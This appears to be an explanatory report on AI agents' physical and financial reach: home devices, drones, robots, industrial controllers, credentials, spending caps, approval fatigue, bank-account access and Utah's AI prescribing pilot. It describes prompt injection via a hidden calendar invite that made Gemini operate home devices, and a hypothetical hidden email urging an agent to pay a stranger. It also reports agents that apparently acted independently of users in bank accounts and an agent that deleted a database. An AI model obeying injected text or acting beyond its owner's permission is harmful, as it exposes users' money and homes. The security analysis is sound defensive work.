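The agent can also switch lights, move blinds or start a vacuum cleaner, but only if the owner has made those devices available to assistants. Home Assistant does not make door locks available by default. It also returns an error if the agent requests a temperature outside the thermostat's range, such as 80 degrees. Many thermostats wait about five minutes before restarting an air conditioner's compressor, which prevents an agent from damaging the compressor by switching it on and off too quickly.

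Larger buildings often use BACnet, a standard that lets ventilation, heating and lighting equipment exchange commands. It ranks commands in 16 priority levels and reserves the top two for protecting life. If the fire system has shut a ventilation damper, an agent's routine command to open it has no effect until the fire system releases the damper. But the original protocol cannot check who is sending a command, so a program that wrongly used the top priority could override commands at every lower level. A newer, secure version of BACnet requires devices to identify themselves, though many buildings still have older equipment.

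Such limits do little to stop an ordinary command that the owner never wanted. In August 2025, the security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed that text hidden in a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant operate home devices. In their demonstration, the user asked only about upcoming appointments, but Gemini then turned off the lights, opened the shutters and switched on a boiler. Every device worked correctly, because the commands were valid and came from an assistant the owner had connected.

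The researchers had told Google about the problem that February, and the company said it knew of no real attack that used it. Google added software to detect hidden instructions and made Gemini ask for confirmation before more sensitive actions. Confirmation is probably more dependable, since a detector can miss a new form of attack, but it works only if people read what they approve. It also makes the assistant less convenient for tasks such as opening the blinds.

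### Vehicles and drones

Carmakers' APIs mostly cover what an owner can do from a phone. Through Tesla's API, an approved program can unlock the doors, warm the cabin, start charging or let someone drive without the key. Newer Teslas accept such commands only if they are signed with a cryptographic key that the owner has added to the car. The API has no command for steering or accelerating, so an agent could let a thief into the car but couldn't drive it away itself.

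An agent can usually use software to tell a drone to take off, fly to a set of coordinates, point its camera and land. The flight controller typically won't start the motors if its sensor readings conflict or it can't determine its position. It can also turn the drone back when the battery runs low and keep it inside a boundary set by the operator. Manufacturers can relax such limits. In January 2025, DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, stopped blocking flights in restricted areas of the United States and began showing pilots a warning instead.

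A flight controller can keep a drone level, but the drone can still fly into a wall unless it also has sensors that detect obstacles. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes the task of using a drone to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs divided the task into five parts: building a map from video, working out the drone's position, flying between rooms, recognising the person and following them. Andon's engineers first solved each part with the help of coding agents, and their results became the standard that models had to match.

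Of 15 models, Claude Fable 5 did best. In simulation, it matched the standard at least once on four of the five parts, but averaged over repeated runs it did so on only three. The part it never matched was building the map, where the best score was about 47% of the standard. Anthropic then tried the model on a real drone. The model followed the person more closely than the engineers' software had, but it flew the drone into a wall because its faulty map showed a doorway there.

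The test covered one office, a few people and a slow drone. Someone who already has a good map could also skip the part that Fable 5 failed, so the crash is weak evidence that a model couldn't be used to follow a person. Even an unreliable system could be dangerous if its user can keep trying.

### Industrial controllers

In factories and waterworks, fast control is usually handled by a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs equipment such as pumps, valves and conveyor belts. It reads its sensors, runs a fixed program and sets its outputs, often every few hundredths of a second or faster. An agent can change a target, such as the water level in a tank, and let the PLC run the pump, so the agent doesn't have to work at that speed.

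Many PLCs accept such changes through Modbus, a protocol from 1979. A request contains the number of a slot in the controller's memory and the value to put there. The controller returns an error if the slot doesn't exist or the request is malformed. The original Modbus has no login, so anyone who can reach the controller over the network can change the value. OPC UA, a newer standard, can require a certificate and let an operator make some values read-only.

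Stein found few public tools for industrial work, but that does little to stop a coding agent, which can write a Modbus request in a few lines. Keeping industrial controllers on a separate network is a stronger barrier.

Dangerous machinery also has protection that doesn't depend on the PLC's ordinary program. A separate safety controller can stop a press when someone opens its guard, and an emergency stop button can cut power to the motor through its own wiring. An agent that changed the press's speed wouldn't disable either one. But some safety controllers can be reprogrammed over a network. In 2017, attackers installed malware known as Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led its staff to discover the attack.

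### A robot dog, with and without Claude

In August 2025, Anthropic tested how much Claude helps people who are new to robots (*Project Fetch*, 2025). It randomly split eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team had a day to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without Claude completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed some wrong information online, gave up on the easiest method and made progress only after the organisers offered a hint. The team without Claude was faster at some later tasks, including writing a program to steer the robot.

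The team with Claude also nearly caused an accident when it told the robot to walk forward at one metre a second for five seconds. The other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off.

Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, describe a repeat in which Claude Opus 4.7 did the programming alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. The times cover the four tasks that both teams and the model completed, and the code totals cover all their work:

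| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for four tasks | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Robot fetched the ball by itself | No | No | No |

With only two teams, the gap between 361 and 181 minutes could be due largely to who was on each team. The gap between 181 minutes and less than ten is too large to explain that way, and Opus 4.7 was similarly quick in most of its three trials. Less than a year earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to the robot without help.

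Fetching the ball was harder because each nudge sent it somewhere slightly different, and the next movement had to correct for that. Claude got the robot behind the ball but couldn't control where the ball went. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked, so the robot was capable of the task.

### A humanoid doing housework

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general models on a broader set of ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. It had five practice attempts at each task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new room with different lighting and details, such as another melody to play or another shelf to reach.

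| Model | Successful attempts out of 100 | Score, including partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

Astra's results varied sharply by task. It had perfect scores on playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. It also walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package in every attempt, as did every other model. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. It succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six.

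Loading was the main weakness. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine in any attempt. Cloth changes shape as the robot grips it, so it is hard to plan for, and a plate has to go into a narrow slot at the right angle. By contrast, a language model can easily work out a sum on an abacus, which many people find hard, and the beads stay where the robot puts them.

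A simulation also leaves out worn joints, slippery plates and the cost of breakage. Artificial Analysis calls this version a research preview. Ten attempts per task are enough to distinguish a 100% success rate from zero, but too few to measure small differences between models.

### Sorting brackets at Mercedes-Benz

Some robots already work on production lines. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action (VLA) model on 10 November. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes its trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. Gemini Robotics ER tracked the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and the robot succeeded 96% of the time.

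Google did not disclose how many attempts it counted, how long each took or whether the robot kept pace with the line. It's also unclear what counted as a success. If the figure refers to single brackets and errors are independent, a container of ten brackets would be completely right only about 66% of the time (0.96^10), compared with 96% if the figure refers to whole containers. Either way, a person or another machine has to catch the errors before they reach a car.

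The robot had also trained for this particular job. 科创板日报's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026) quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that a few weeks of additional training improved performance markedly, and that performance fell only slightly on the real line. Google's robots are less consistent on more varied tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the new model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, up from zero for the earlier one, but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52%. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a robot using the previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb and 36% of attempts to screw one in.

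Cost may hold robots back for longer than skill does. Anthropic's index of US job tasks, *What work can robots do?*, found that today's robots can perform about 75% of physical tasks, though usually only under restricted conditions. They can compete on cost for just 0.3%.

Google has also tested whether people can get its models to make a robot do something dangerous. Its new benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, contains hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. 凤凰网科技 reports that the general model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. The 99.5% does not apply to Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moved the arms at Mercedes-Benz. Many robot arms designed to work beside people also stop when they meet unexpected force, even if the model has not recognised a harmful request.

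## Who lets an agent act: credentials, limits and approval

An agent with a tool for paying bills may still be unable to pay one, because the tool only sends a request to another service. Whether the service accepts it depends on the agent's authority, meaning its technical and legal permission to act. A bank might refuse a payment because the agent's key only lets it read the account. A model might fill in a prescription correctly, but US law generally requires a licensed person to issue it.

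### Access without the password

Many online services let users delegate access through OAuth, the standard that apps use to request permission to read your calendar, for example. Signing in to the Gmail server works this way. The consent screen lists the permissions, called scopes, that the agent's software requests. The software then receives an access token that covers only the scopes the user accepts, and the service refuses any call outside them.

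The agent never receives the password, and the user can cancel its access without changing the password. Gmail has separate permissions, called scopes, for reading and sending mail, so an agent with only the reading scope can't send a message.

A scope limits the kind of action an agent can take but rarely the details. With permission to send mail, an agent can write to one colleague or to everyone the user has ever emailed. A scope can also allow more than the task requires. Gmail's scope for managing drafts also allows sending, so a user who wants an agent only to write drafts has to rely on the agent's software to leave out the send function.

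Another weakness is that the user agrees once, but the agent may act for months. The Financial Data Exchange (FDX), an industry body that sets standards for sharing financial data, describes users who let an agent act on their consent over long periods without being present, and agents that complete the authorisation themselves, in its *Exploration Brief Agentic AI Open Finance* (2026). An agent that controls a browser in which the user is already logged in may be able to click "Allow" on a new request, and the service would probably record that click as the user's consent.

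### Keys that expire

Services can also limit how long a credential works, so that a thief who finds an expired one in an old log can't use it. OAuth access tokens often last about an hour, and AWS can issue temporary credentials that last only 15 minutes.

Expiry gives much less protection against a mistake that an agent makes while the key still works. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. Many services also issue a refresh token, which lets the software get new access tokens without asking the user again, so an agent with a one-hour token may keep its access until the user cancels it.

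### Budgets and lists of shops

A payment protocol such as x402 doesn't set how much an agent may spend, so the limit has to come from the wallet or the software around it. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) describes one such system, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore payments, which became generally available on 18 August. AgentCore connects to wallets from Coinbase and Stripe's Privy. Developers set a budget and an expiry time for each payment session, and AgentCore checks every proposed payment against the budget before signing it.

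The check works even if an attacker has hijacked the model, as long as the agent can't reach the wallet's key by another route. It would also stop an agent stuck in a loop of small purchases. But the budget covers only one session, so total spending has no limit if the developer's program opens a new session whenever the last one runs out of money. The agent could also spend the whole budget on useless data.

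A merchant list restricts who can receive an agent's payments. Signed mandates and some virtual cards for agents can include one. The list blocks payments to unlisted merchants but not bad purchases from approved ones, and it offers little protection if an approved merchant is a marketplace with thousands of unknown sellers.

According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, the US brokerage Robinhood offers accounts for agents that keep their funds separate, set limits and include a kill switch, while the customer bears the risk. Keeping the funds separate is probably the most dependable of these measures because it caps the loss even if nobody is watching, whereas a kill switch helps only if the customer notices the problem in time.

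### One agent with three different keys

Suppose the owner of the pottery studio asks an agent to look after the studio's payment account. A $38 bill for glaze arrives, followed by an email with hidden instructions to send money to a stranger. Each column below has the same model and tools but a different credential. The capped key also lets the agent read the account.

| What the agent tries to do | Read-only key | Key capped at $50 a day | Owner's full login |
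|---|---|---|---|
| Check the balance | Works | Works | Works |
| Pay the $38 bill | Refused | Works | Works |
| Pay it again the same day by mistake | Refused | Refused, because the total would be $76 | Works |
| Send $2,000 to the stranger | Refused | Refused | Works, unless the service asks for another check |
| Send the stranger $50 a day for 30 days | Refused | Works, for a total loss of $1,500 | Works |
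| Replace the phone number on the account | Refused | Refused | Works, unless the service asks for another check |

With the read-only key, the owner has to pay the bill herself. If the agent can also send email, it could still forward her balance to the stranger.

With the capped key, the loss depends on how soon she looks at the account. If she checks every two days, she loses at most $100 before she notices. The cap wouldn't stop a duplicate payment made the next day. A merchant list containing only the glaze supplier would stop the payments to the stranger, but not the duplicate.

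A full account login is the hardest credential to contain because the agent can change the account as well as use it. If the agent replaces the owner's phone number, any warning from the payment service goes to someone else. The service may also be unable to tell that someone other than the owner is logged in.

### Which agent is calling, and for whom

When an agent visits a website without logging in, the site may be unable to tell whether the visitor is a customer's assistant or a fraudster. Companies are developing several ways for agents to identify themselves, including Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. Typically, the agent's operator signs each request so the site can check who sent it.

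Cloudflare introduced identities and wallets for agents on its platform in August. *Cloudflare Issues AI Agents a Wallet and Identity* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that these link an agent to the person or organisation that owns it and let the agent make purchases within limits set by its creator. Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents, are developing a standard called Poppy for personal agents. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that the standard covers how an agent identifies itself, gets the customer's permission and works with a company on tasks from buying a sweater to applying for a mortgage.

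These marks make it harder to impersonate a known agent, and they give a site someone to contact after a bad order. They don't prove that the owner wanted a particular action, since a hijacked agent still has its owner's mark. They also don't help a site detect an unmarked agent that uses an ordinary browser. Sites could refuse all unmarked visitors that behave like software, but they would sometimes turn away people too.

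### Asking a person first

An approval request like the Gmail server's lets the user catch mistakes that a fixed limit would miss, such as a tactless email or the wrong shoes at a price within the limit. But this only works if the user reads the request.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But someone who has approved fifty harmless commands is likely to look less closely at the next one, a problem known as approval fatigue.

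Many users eventually turn off approval requests. Anthropic's 2026 study of agent use found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. The share was over 40% among people who had used it for around 750 sessions. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

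Watching an agent is a reasonable way to supervise code on a test machine, where a programmer can usually undo a bad edit, but a poor way to supervise payments or email, which may be sent before anyone interrupts. The figures cover only one coding product, and people who use agents for shopping or banking may behave differently.

Asking users to approve only consequential steps would probably reduce approval fatigue. In August, the German bank Scalable Capital let customers connect ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to its investment platform. Hong reports that the assistants can analyse a portfolio without approval, but the customer has to approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. A customer who hurriedly approves a bad trade could still lose money, but an attacker couldn't use the assistant to send the savings elsewhere.

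### How much freedom companies give their agents

Companies that deployed agents in 2025 mostly supervised them closely. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They found that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five.

These two percentages come from 60 answers about agents in production or pilot use, not from all 306 respondents. Chance alone could move the 68% by about 12 percentage points in either direction. The researchers recruited people through their own networks and through events about agents, and they caution against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

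The number of steps is also only a rough measure of an agent's authority, since one payment can matter more than reading a hundred web pages. The interviews provide better evidence of authority. Sixteen of the 20 teams gave their agents a structured workflow instead of letting them plan freely. The one team that allowed unconstrained exploration limited it to a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't affect live systems.

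Teams also restricted what the agents could change. One agent investigates faults in live systems but can only write reports for engineers. Another has the same permissions as the employee who uses it. Agents that deal with people outside the company often need approval at critical steps. But 69% of the deployed agents in the survey retrieve confidential data, and read-only access doesn't prevent them from leaking it.

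The builders' main difficulty was reliability, and they used these limits to manage it. Models have improved a lot since the study ended in November 2025, so companies may have relaxed some of the limits. But even a more reliable model can receive hidden instructions or a badly worded request, so there is still a case for limits.

### Agents inside customers' bank accounts

Some consumers have given agents much more freedom than these companies did. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that major US banks have found outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts. The customers had generally given the agents permission and their own login details. Mills says in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) that this breaks the banks' terms of service, because the banks haven't vetted the agents. These customers' choice corresponds to the full login in the pottery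 studio example.

Mills' unnamed sources said that some agents also contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. The sources also said that many banks can't tell whether a user directed an agent's activity. The reports of independent action are therefore weak evidence that agents are disobeying customers, but these banks can't rule it out. Morgan Stanley said it had not observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms.

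In response, Morgan Stanley has begun blocking agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October that admitting any outside agent would be "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", as Hong reports. JPMorgan said it stops agents it detects using customers' credentials, but supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers.

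These providers offer a safer way to read an account. Meta's agent Muse can use one of them, Plaid, to see a customer's balances, transactions and investments. Most banks have authorised read-only access for agents or are moving towards it, and they already allow it for budgeting apps such as Quicken.

Customers who want an agent to pay a bill have fewer options. According to FDX's *AI and Open Finance* (2026), most financial data providers in North America have not built a way for outside companies to take actions for consumers, except in special partnerships. For many customers, sharing their password may be the only way to have the agent complete the payment.

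Blocking agents will probably not remove the temptation to share credentials. Agents that identify themselves are the easiest to block, but one that works through the customer's own browser can look just like the customer. FDX argues for making the official route work better than sharing credentials. A key that allowed only small payments to companies on an approved list would meet much of the demand and limit the damage from a mistake. Banks would still have to build it and decide who pays when something goes wrong, so their caution is understandable. American Banker reports that one expert urged banks to send agents through a controlled "choke point" until regulators set rules.

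### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Medicine offers an example of a government widening an agent's authority in stages. State and federal laws technically don't let AI handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But Utah waived its requirements for a programme that renews existing prescriptions, and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

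In October, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which its AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Adult patients pay $4.99 a month, fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The AI handles only treatments applied to the skin. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients who need other drugs go to Nolla's clinicians.

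ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the company's plan:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case after the AI has issued the prescription, at least weekly |
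| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. Nolla needs written approval from the state to move on, and it must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

These targets can detect common problems but not rare ones. Even if none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could still be about 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne creams but would be much less reassuring for a drug that can kill. The agreement target also allows five disputed prescriptions in 100, and a disagreement over a cream's strength matters less than a missed allergy.

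In the third stage, about nine in ten prescriptions get no physician review unless something goes wrong. Weekly check-ins with patients provide some protection because, according to KSL, people who don't get the results they want are referred to a clinician. The check-ins work best for problems the patient can see.

Nolla's legal permission is also narrow. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes the state's rules for 12 months and only for the services in Nolla's proposal. The company can't offer anything else under the agreement unless all parties sign an amendment. The company's terms of service also can't exclude liability for physical harm caused by the AI's outputs.

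An agent's authority doesn't always expand as planned. The prescription renewal programme run by Doctronic has similar stages. Healthesystems describes a plan for physicians to review the first 250 patients' renewals before these reach a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. In April, Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending the programme, arguing that renewals require a new clinical assessment. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that in November a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request.

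The largest change in these plans comes when the AI starts issuing prescriptions before anyone has checked them. Liu and Liu propose five levels of clinical autonomy in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (2026), and treat this step as the boundary between "human-confirmed execution" and "bounded delegated action". On their scale, Nolla's AI would cross that boundary between the first and second stages. Moving to the third stage reduces the checking but doesn't give the AI a new kind of authority.

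Utah officials have proposed a similar boundary in law. On 24 November, they published a draft for the 2027 legislative session, summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed clinician evaluating a specific output for a specific patient before it reaches them. The clinician must be able to change or reject the output. Checking a sample or checking afterwards wouldn't count, so neither of Nolla's later stages would qualify. Systems like Nolla's could run only under a temporary agreement with the state, as Nolla's does now.

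The draft also addresses approval fatigue. A review wouldn't count if the clinician had too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge each one. It also wouldn't count if the output went ahead unless the clinician stopped it, which is roughly how many experienced users supervise Claude Code.

If the draft becomes law, patients could sue whoever controls a system that acts before a clinician's review, as they could sue a doctor for malpractice. Those in control would include the developer and anyone able in practice to configure or disable the system. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. A hospital that turned off a safeguard to save its doctors time might have to pay for the harm that followed.

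## What callable actions add to what a model knows

In October 2026, Utah let Nolla's AI issue prescriptions for acne cream. The AI could presumably have picked a suitable cream before then, so the permission changed what it could do without changing what it knew. People who talk about an AI system's capabilities may mean what its model can correctly plan, what an agent with particular tools and authority could do, or what deployed agents actually do.

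| | What it depends on | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can plan | Mostly its training | Questions and exercises without tools |
| What an agent could do | The model, its tools and its authority | Tests with real or simulated tools |
| What deployed agents do | All of these, and what people ask for, pay for and permit | Logs, payment records and reports of incidents |

Stein makes a similar distinction about harm. The underlying model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, and the agent's tools determine whether the misbehaviour changes anything outside the conversation. An agent that can only read and analyse may deceive its user, but it can't transfer money out of a bank account.

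Evidence about deployed agents is the most limited of the three because it comes mainly from download counts and the logs of a few platforms. Much of what people believe about agents' effects is therefore inferred from what agents could do.

### Five steps and a missing tool

A simple formula shows why one tool can matter so much. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose the owner of the pottery studio wants an agent to handle refunds. For each cancelled class, the agent has to find the booking, check the refund policy, work out the amount, send the money and write to the customer. The chance that it finishes without a person is:

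*P* = (*a*₁ × *p*₁) × (*a*₂ × *p*₂) × … × (*a*ₙ × *p*ₙ)

Here *n* is the number of steps, and *p*ᵢ is the chance that the agent does step *i* correctly. The value of *a*ᵢ is 1 if the agent has a tool for that step and the authority to use it, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, but its key to the payment account is read-only. Then *a*₄ is 0, and so is *P*. If the owner replaces the key with one that allows refunds, *P* rises to 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, with the same model. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would then raise *P* to about 0.95.

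| Chance of getting each step right | Read-only key | Key that allows refunds | The same, for a task of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.00001 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

Improving the model makes no difference with the read-only key, at least by this measure. The best model gains the most from the better key, and its lead grows as tasks get longer.

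A missing tool limits the agent less than a *P* of 0 suggests. The owner can send the money herself and leave the other four steps to the agent, which would get all four right 81% of the time if its chance of success on each is 0.95. The formula also covers only one way to do the task. An agent with a browser and the owner's login might send the refund through the payment company's website, so removing one tool doesn't always bring *P* back to 0.

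Multiplying the chances assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is often false, partly because agents can retry. If the agent always noticed a failed step and could safely try once more, its chance on each step would rise from 0.95 to 0.9975, and *P* would be about 0.99. Retrying works for a search that returns an error, but an agent won't retry a mistake it doesn't notice, and retrying a refund that did go through pays the customer twice.

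Errors can also share a cause. Suppose the agent misreads the policy in 5% of cases, gets every step wrong in those cases, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Each step is then right 95% of the time, and so is the whole task. Multiplying the success rates of five steps would give 0.77, which is too low.

Shared errors do more damage when one agent checks another. If both agents miss 5% of bad refunds and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.25% get past the pair. If both run on the same model and overlook the same things, close to 5% could get past.

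An agent that makes one error in 1,000 actions is very reliable by the standards of the table, and would finish the five steps 99.5% of the time. But agents taking a million such actions a day would make about 1,000 errors a day. That volume is plausible, since GitHub's coding agents averaged nearly 60,000 tool calls a day in popular public projects alone. Most of their errors were probably as harmless as opening the wrong file.

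Errors that average 1,000 a day may also come in bursts. Many agents run on the same few models, and Stein points out that a fault in a widely used model reaches every agent built on it. A bad update could cause a month's 30,000 errors in one afternoon. A bank's complaints department could probably learn to handle a steady 1,000 a day, but 30,000 at once would be harder.

### The same models with different tools

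In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), written before agents could do much, Tom Davidson and his co-authors reviewed techniques such as giving a model tools, prompting it better and organising its work with other software. They expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement. For most techniques this was more than fivefold, and for some more than twentyfold. Techniques that involved further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

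Those figures describe much weaker models, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The unit also can't measure the value of a tool that an action requires, because no amount of training compute would let a model send an email without a tool that sends it.

More recent experiments hold the model fixed and change only how it reaches a service. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, built four mock online shops and gave agents 91 shopping tasks. Agents running on the same four models used either the shops' web pages or MCP tools. Their F1 score, which is lower when an agent misses the right products or adds wrong ones, rose from 0.67 with web pages to 0.75 with MCP, while the average time per task fell from 291 seconds to 62. F1 for filling baskets and checking out rose from 0.77 to 0.92.

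Some of this gain may come from better search rather than from MCP, since the MCP servers searched for products by meaning, while the agents on the web pages had to use each shop's ordinary search box. On vague requests, such as finding a compact keyboard suited to remote work, the agents did slightly better with web pages (0.63) than with the MCP tools (0.59).

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on desktop programs. The agents could always click and type, and in half the runs they could also call MCP tools that do in one step what might take several clicks. OpenAI's o3, which was poor at clicking, completed 8.3% of tasks without the tools and 20.4% with them. Claude 4 Sonnet was much better at clicking and gained less. But on tasks that called for four rounds of tool use, it failed every time without the tools and succeeded 16.7% of the time with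 them.

*ToolCUA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study using the same benchmark, found instead that adding tools lowered the success rate of all five existing models tested. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate fell the most, even though the model took fewer steps. Only a small model the researchers trained to choose between clicking and calling tools improved when it could do both, from 42.9% to 46.8%.

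| Study | Model | Clicking and typing only | With MCP tools as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, up to 15 steps | OpenAI o3 | 8.3% | 20.4% |
| Jia and colleagues, up to 15 steps | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 20.5% |
| Jia and colleagues, up to 50 steps | Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.3% |
| Hu and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet | 47.7% | 43.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.9% | 48.4% |

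The two teams share members but disagree about whether tools help Claude 4 Sonnet. Hu and colleagues left out tasks that can't be completed, which may account for part of the difference. Details of the set-up probably matter too, because these results are quite sensitive to them. When Jia and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools instead of only those for the program in use, its success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. Putting the tool descriptions in random order raised it to 22.7%.

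The common claim that a new API raises the reach of every existing model at once is right about access but unreliable about skill. In the formula's terms, a new API can turn *a*ᵢ from 0 to 1 for any model whose users connect it, as the sending tool on Google's Gmail server did. In these results, though, the desktop agents could already reach their programs by clicking, so *a*ᵢ was usually 1 from the start and the tools affected only *p*ᵢ, which they could raise or lower.

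Tools matter least when a task doesn't require changing anything. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) compared agents with and without tools on problems such as chart reading and mathematics. The agents with tools solved few problems that the others didn't, and many of their tool calls only confirmed an answer the model could have reached anyway.

### Which models gain most

According to the formula, better models should gain more from the same new tool. Cao and Liu (2026), in *PSE*, seem at first to contradict this. They gave three Claude models 600 simulated office tasks in fields such as sales, finance and human resources. Normally the agents had to search for the APIs they needed. In a second condition, they received a list of APIs and a description of how people usually work in the task's field.

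| Model | Searching for APIs | With the list and the description | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% | 55% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26% | 53% | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 14% | 38% | 24 |

Haiku, the smallest model, gained about as many points as Opus, and it scored higher with the extra help than Opus did without it. The paper's text gives starting scores of 29% for Opus and 5% for Haiku, both lower than in its table. If the text is right, Haiku gained more than Opus.

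But the agents could already find and call the APIs, so the extra help was mostly knowledge of which ones to use and in what order. Opus had written the descriptions, and the lists came from the APIs that the test tasks specified. Another part of the study suggests that this helped Haiku so much because planning was its main weakness and the descriptions supplied much of the plan. When Cao and Liu let Haiku take over one part of the work from Opus, success fell to 19% if Haiku decided what to do next, 23% if it filled in the arguments, and 26% if it chose the API.

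The results for o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet fit the same explanation. A tool that replaces a skill helps models that lack it, but a tool that supplies a missing step should most help models that can do all the other steps. Many tools do both, so nobody can say in general which models will gain more.

An office market run by Anthropic comes closer to testing the missing-step case. *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees each got $100 and an agent that bought and sold belongings for them in a Slack channel without consulting anyone. In the run with binding deals, the agents made 186, worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person.

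Anthropic also ran the market three more times as a simulation. In two of the four runs, it randomly assigned each person's agent either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. It sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. The agents could trade only through the same channel, so these differences show how much better Opus used it.

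Participants hardly noticed whether Opus or Haiku represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred Haiku's. They also rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and one agent bought its owner a snowboard he already had, so the experiment is weak evidence about prices in a real market. But it does suggest that users' satisfaction is a poor measure of how well an agent acts for them.

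An interface can also become more useful without changing, because the models that use it improve. Claude Opus 4.7 could program the same robot dog that Opus 4.1 had failed to connect to, although Ilie and colleagues write that Anthropic had made no special effort to improve its models at robotics. A company that judges an API safe for agents may therefore need to reassess it when better models arrive.

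### A shop with people as its hands

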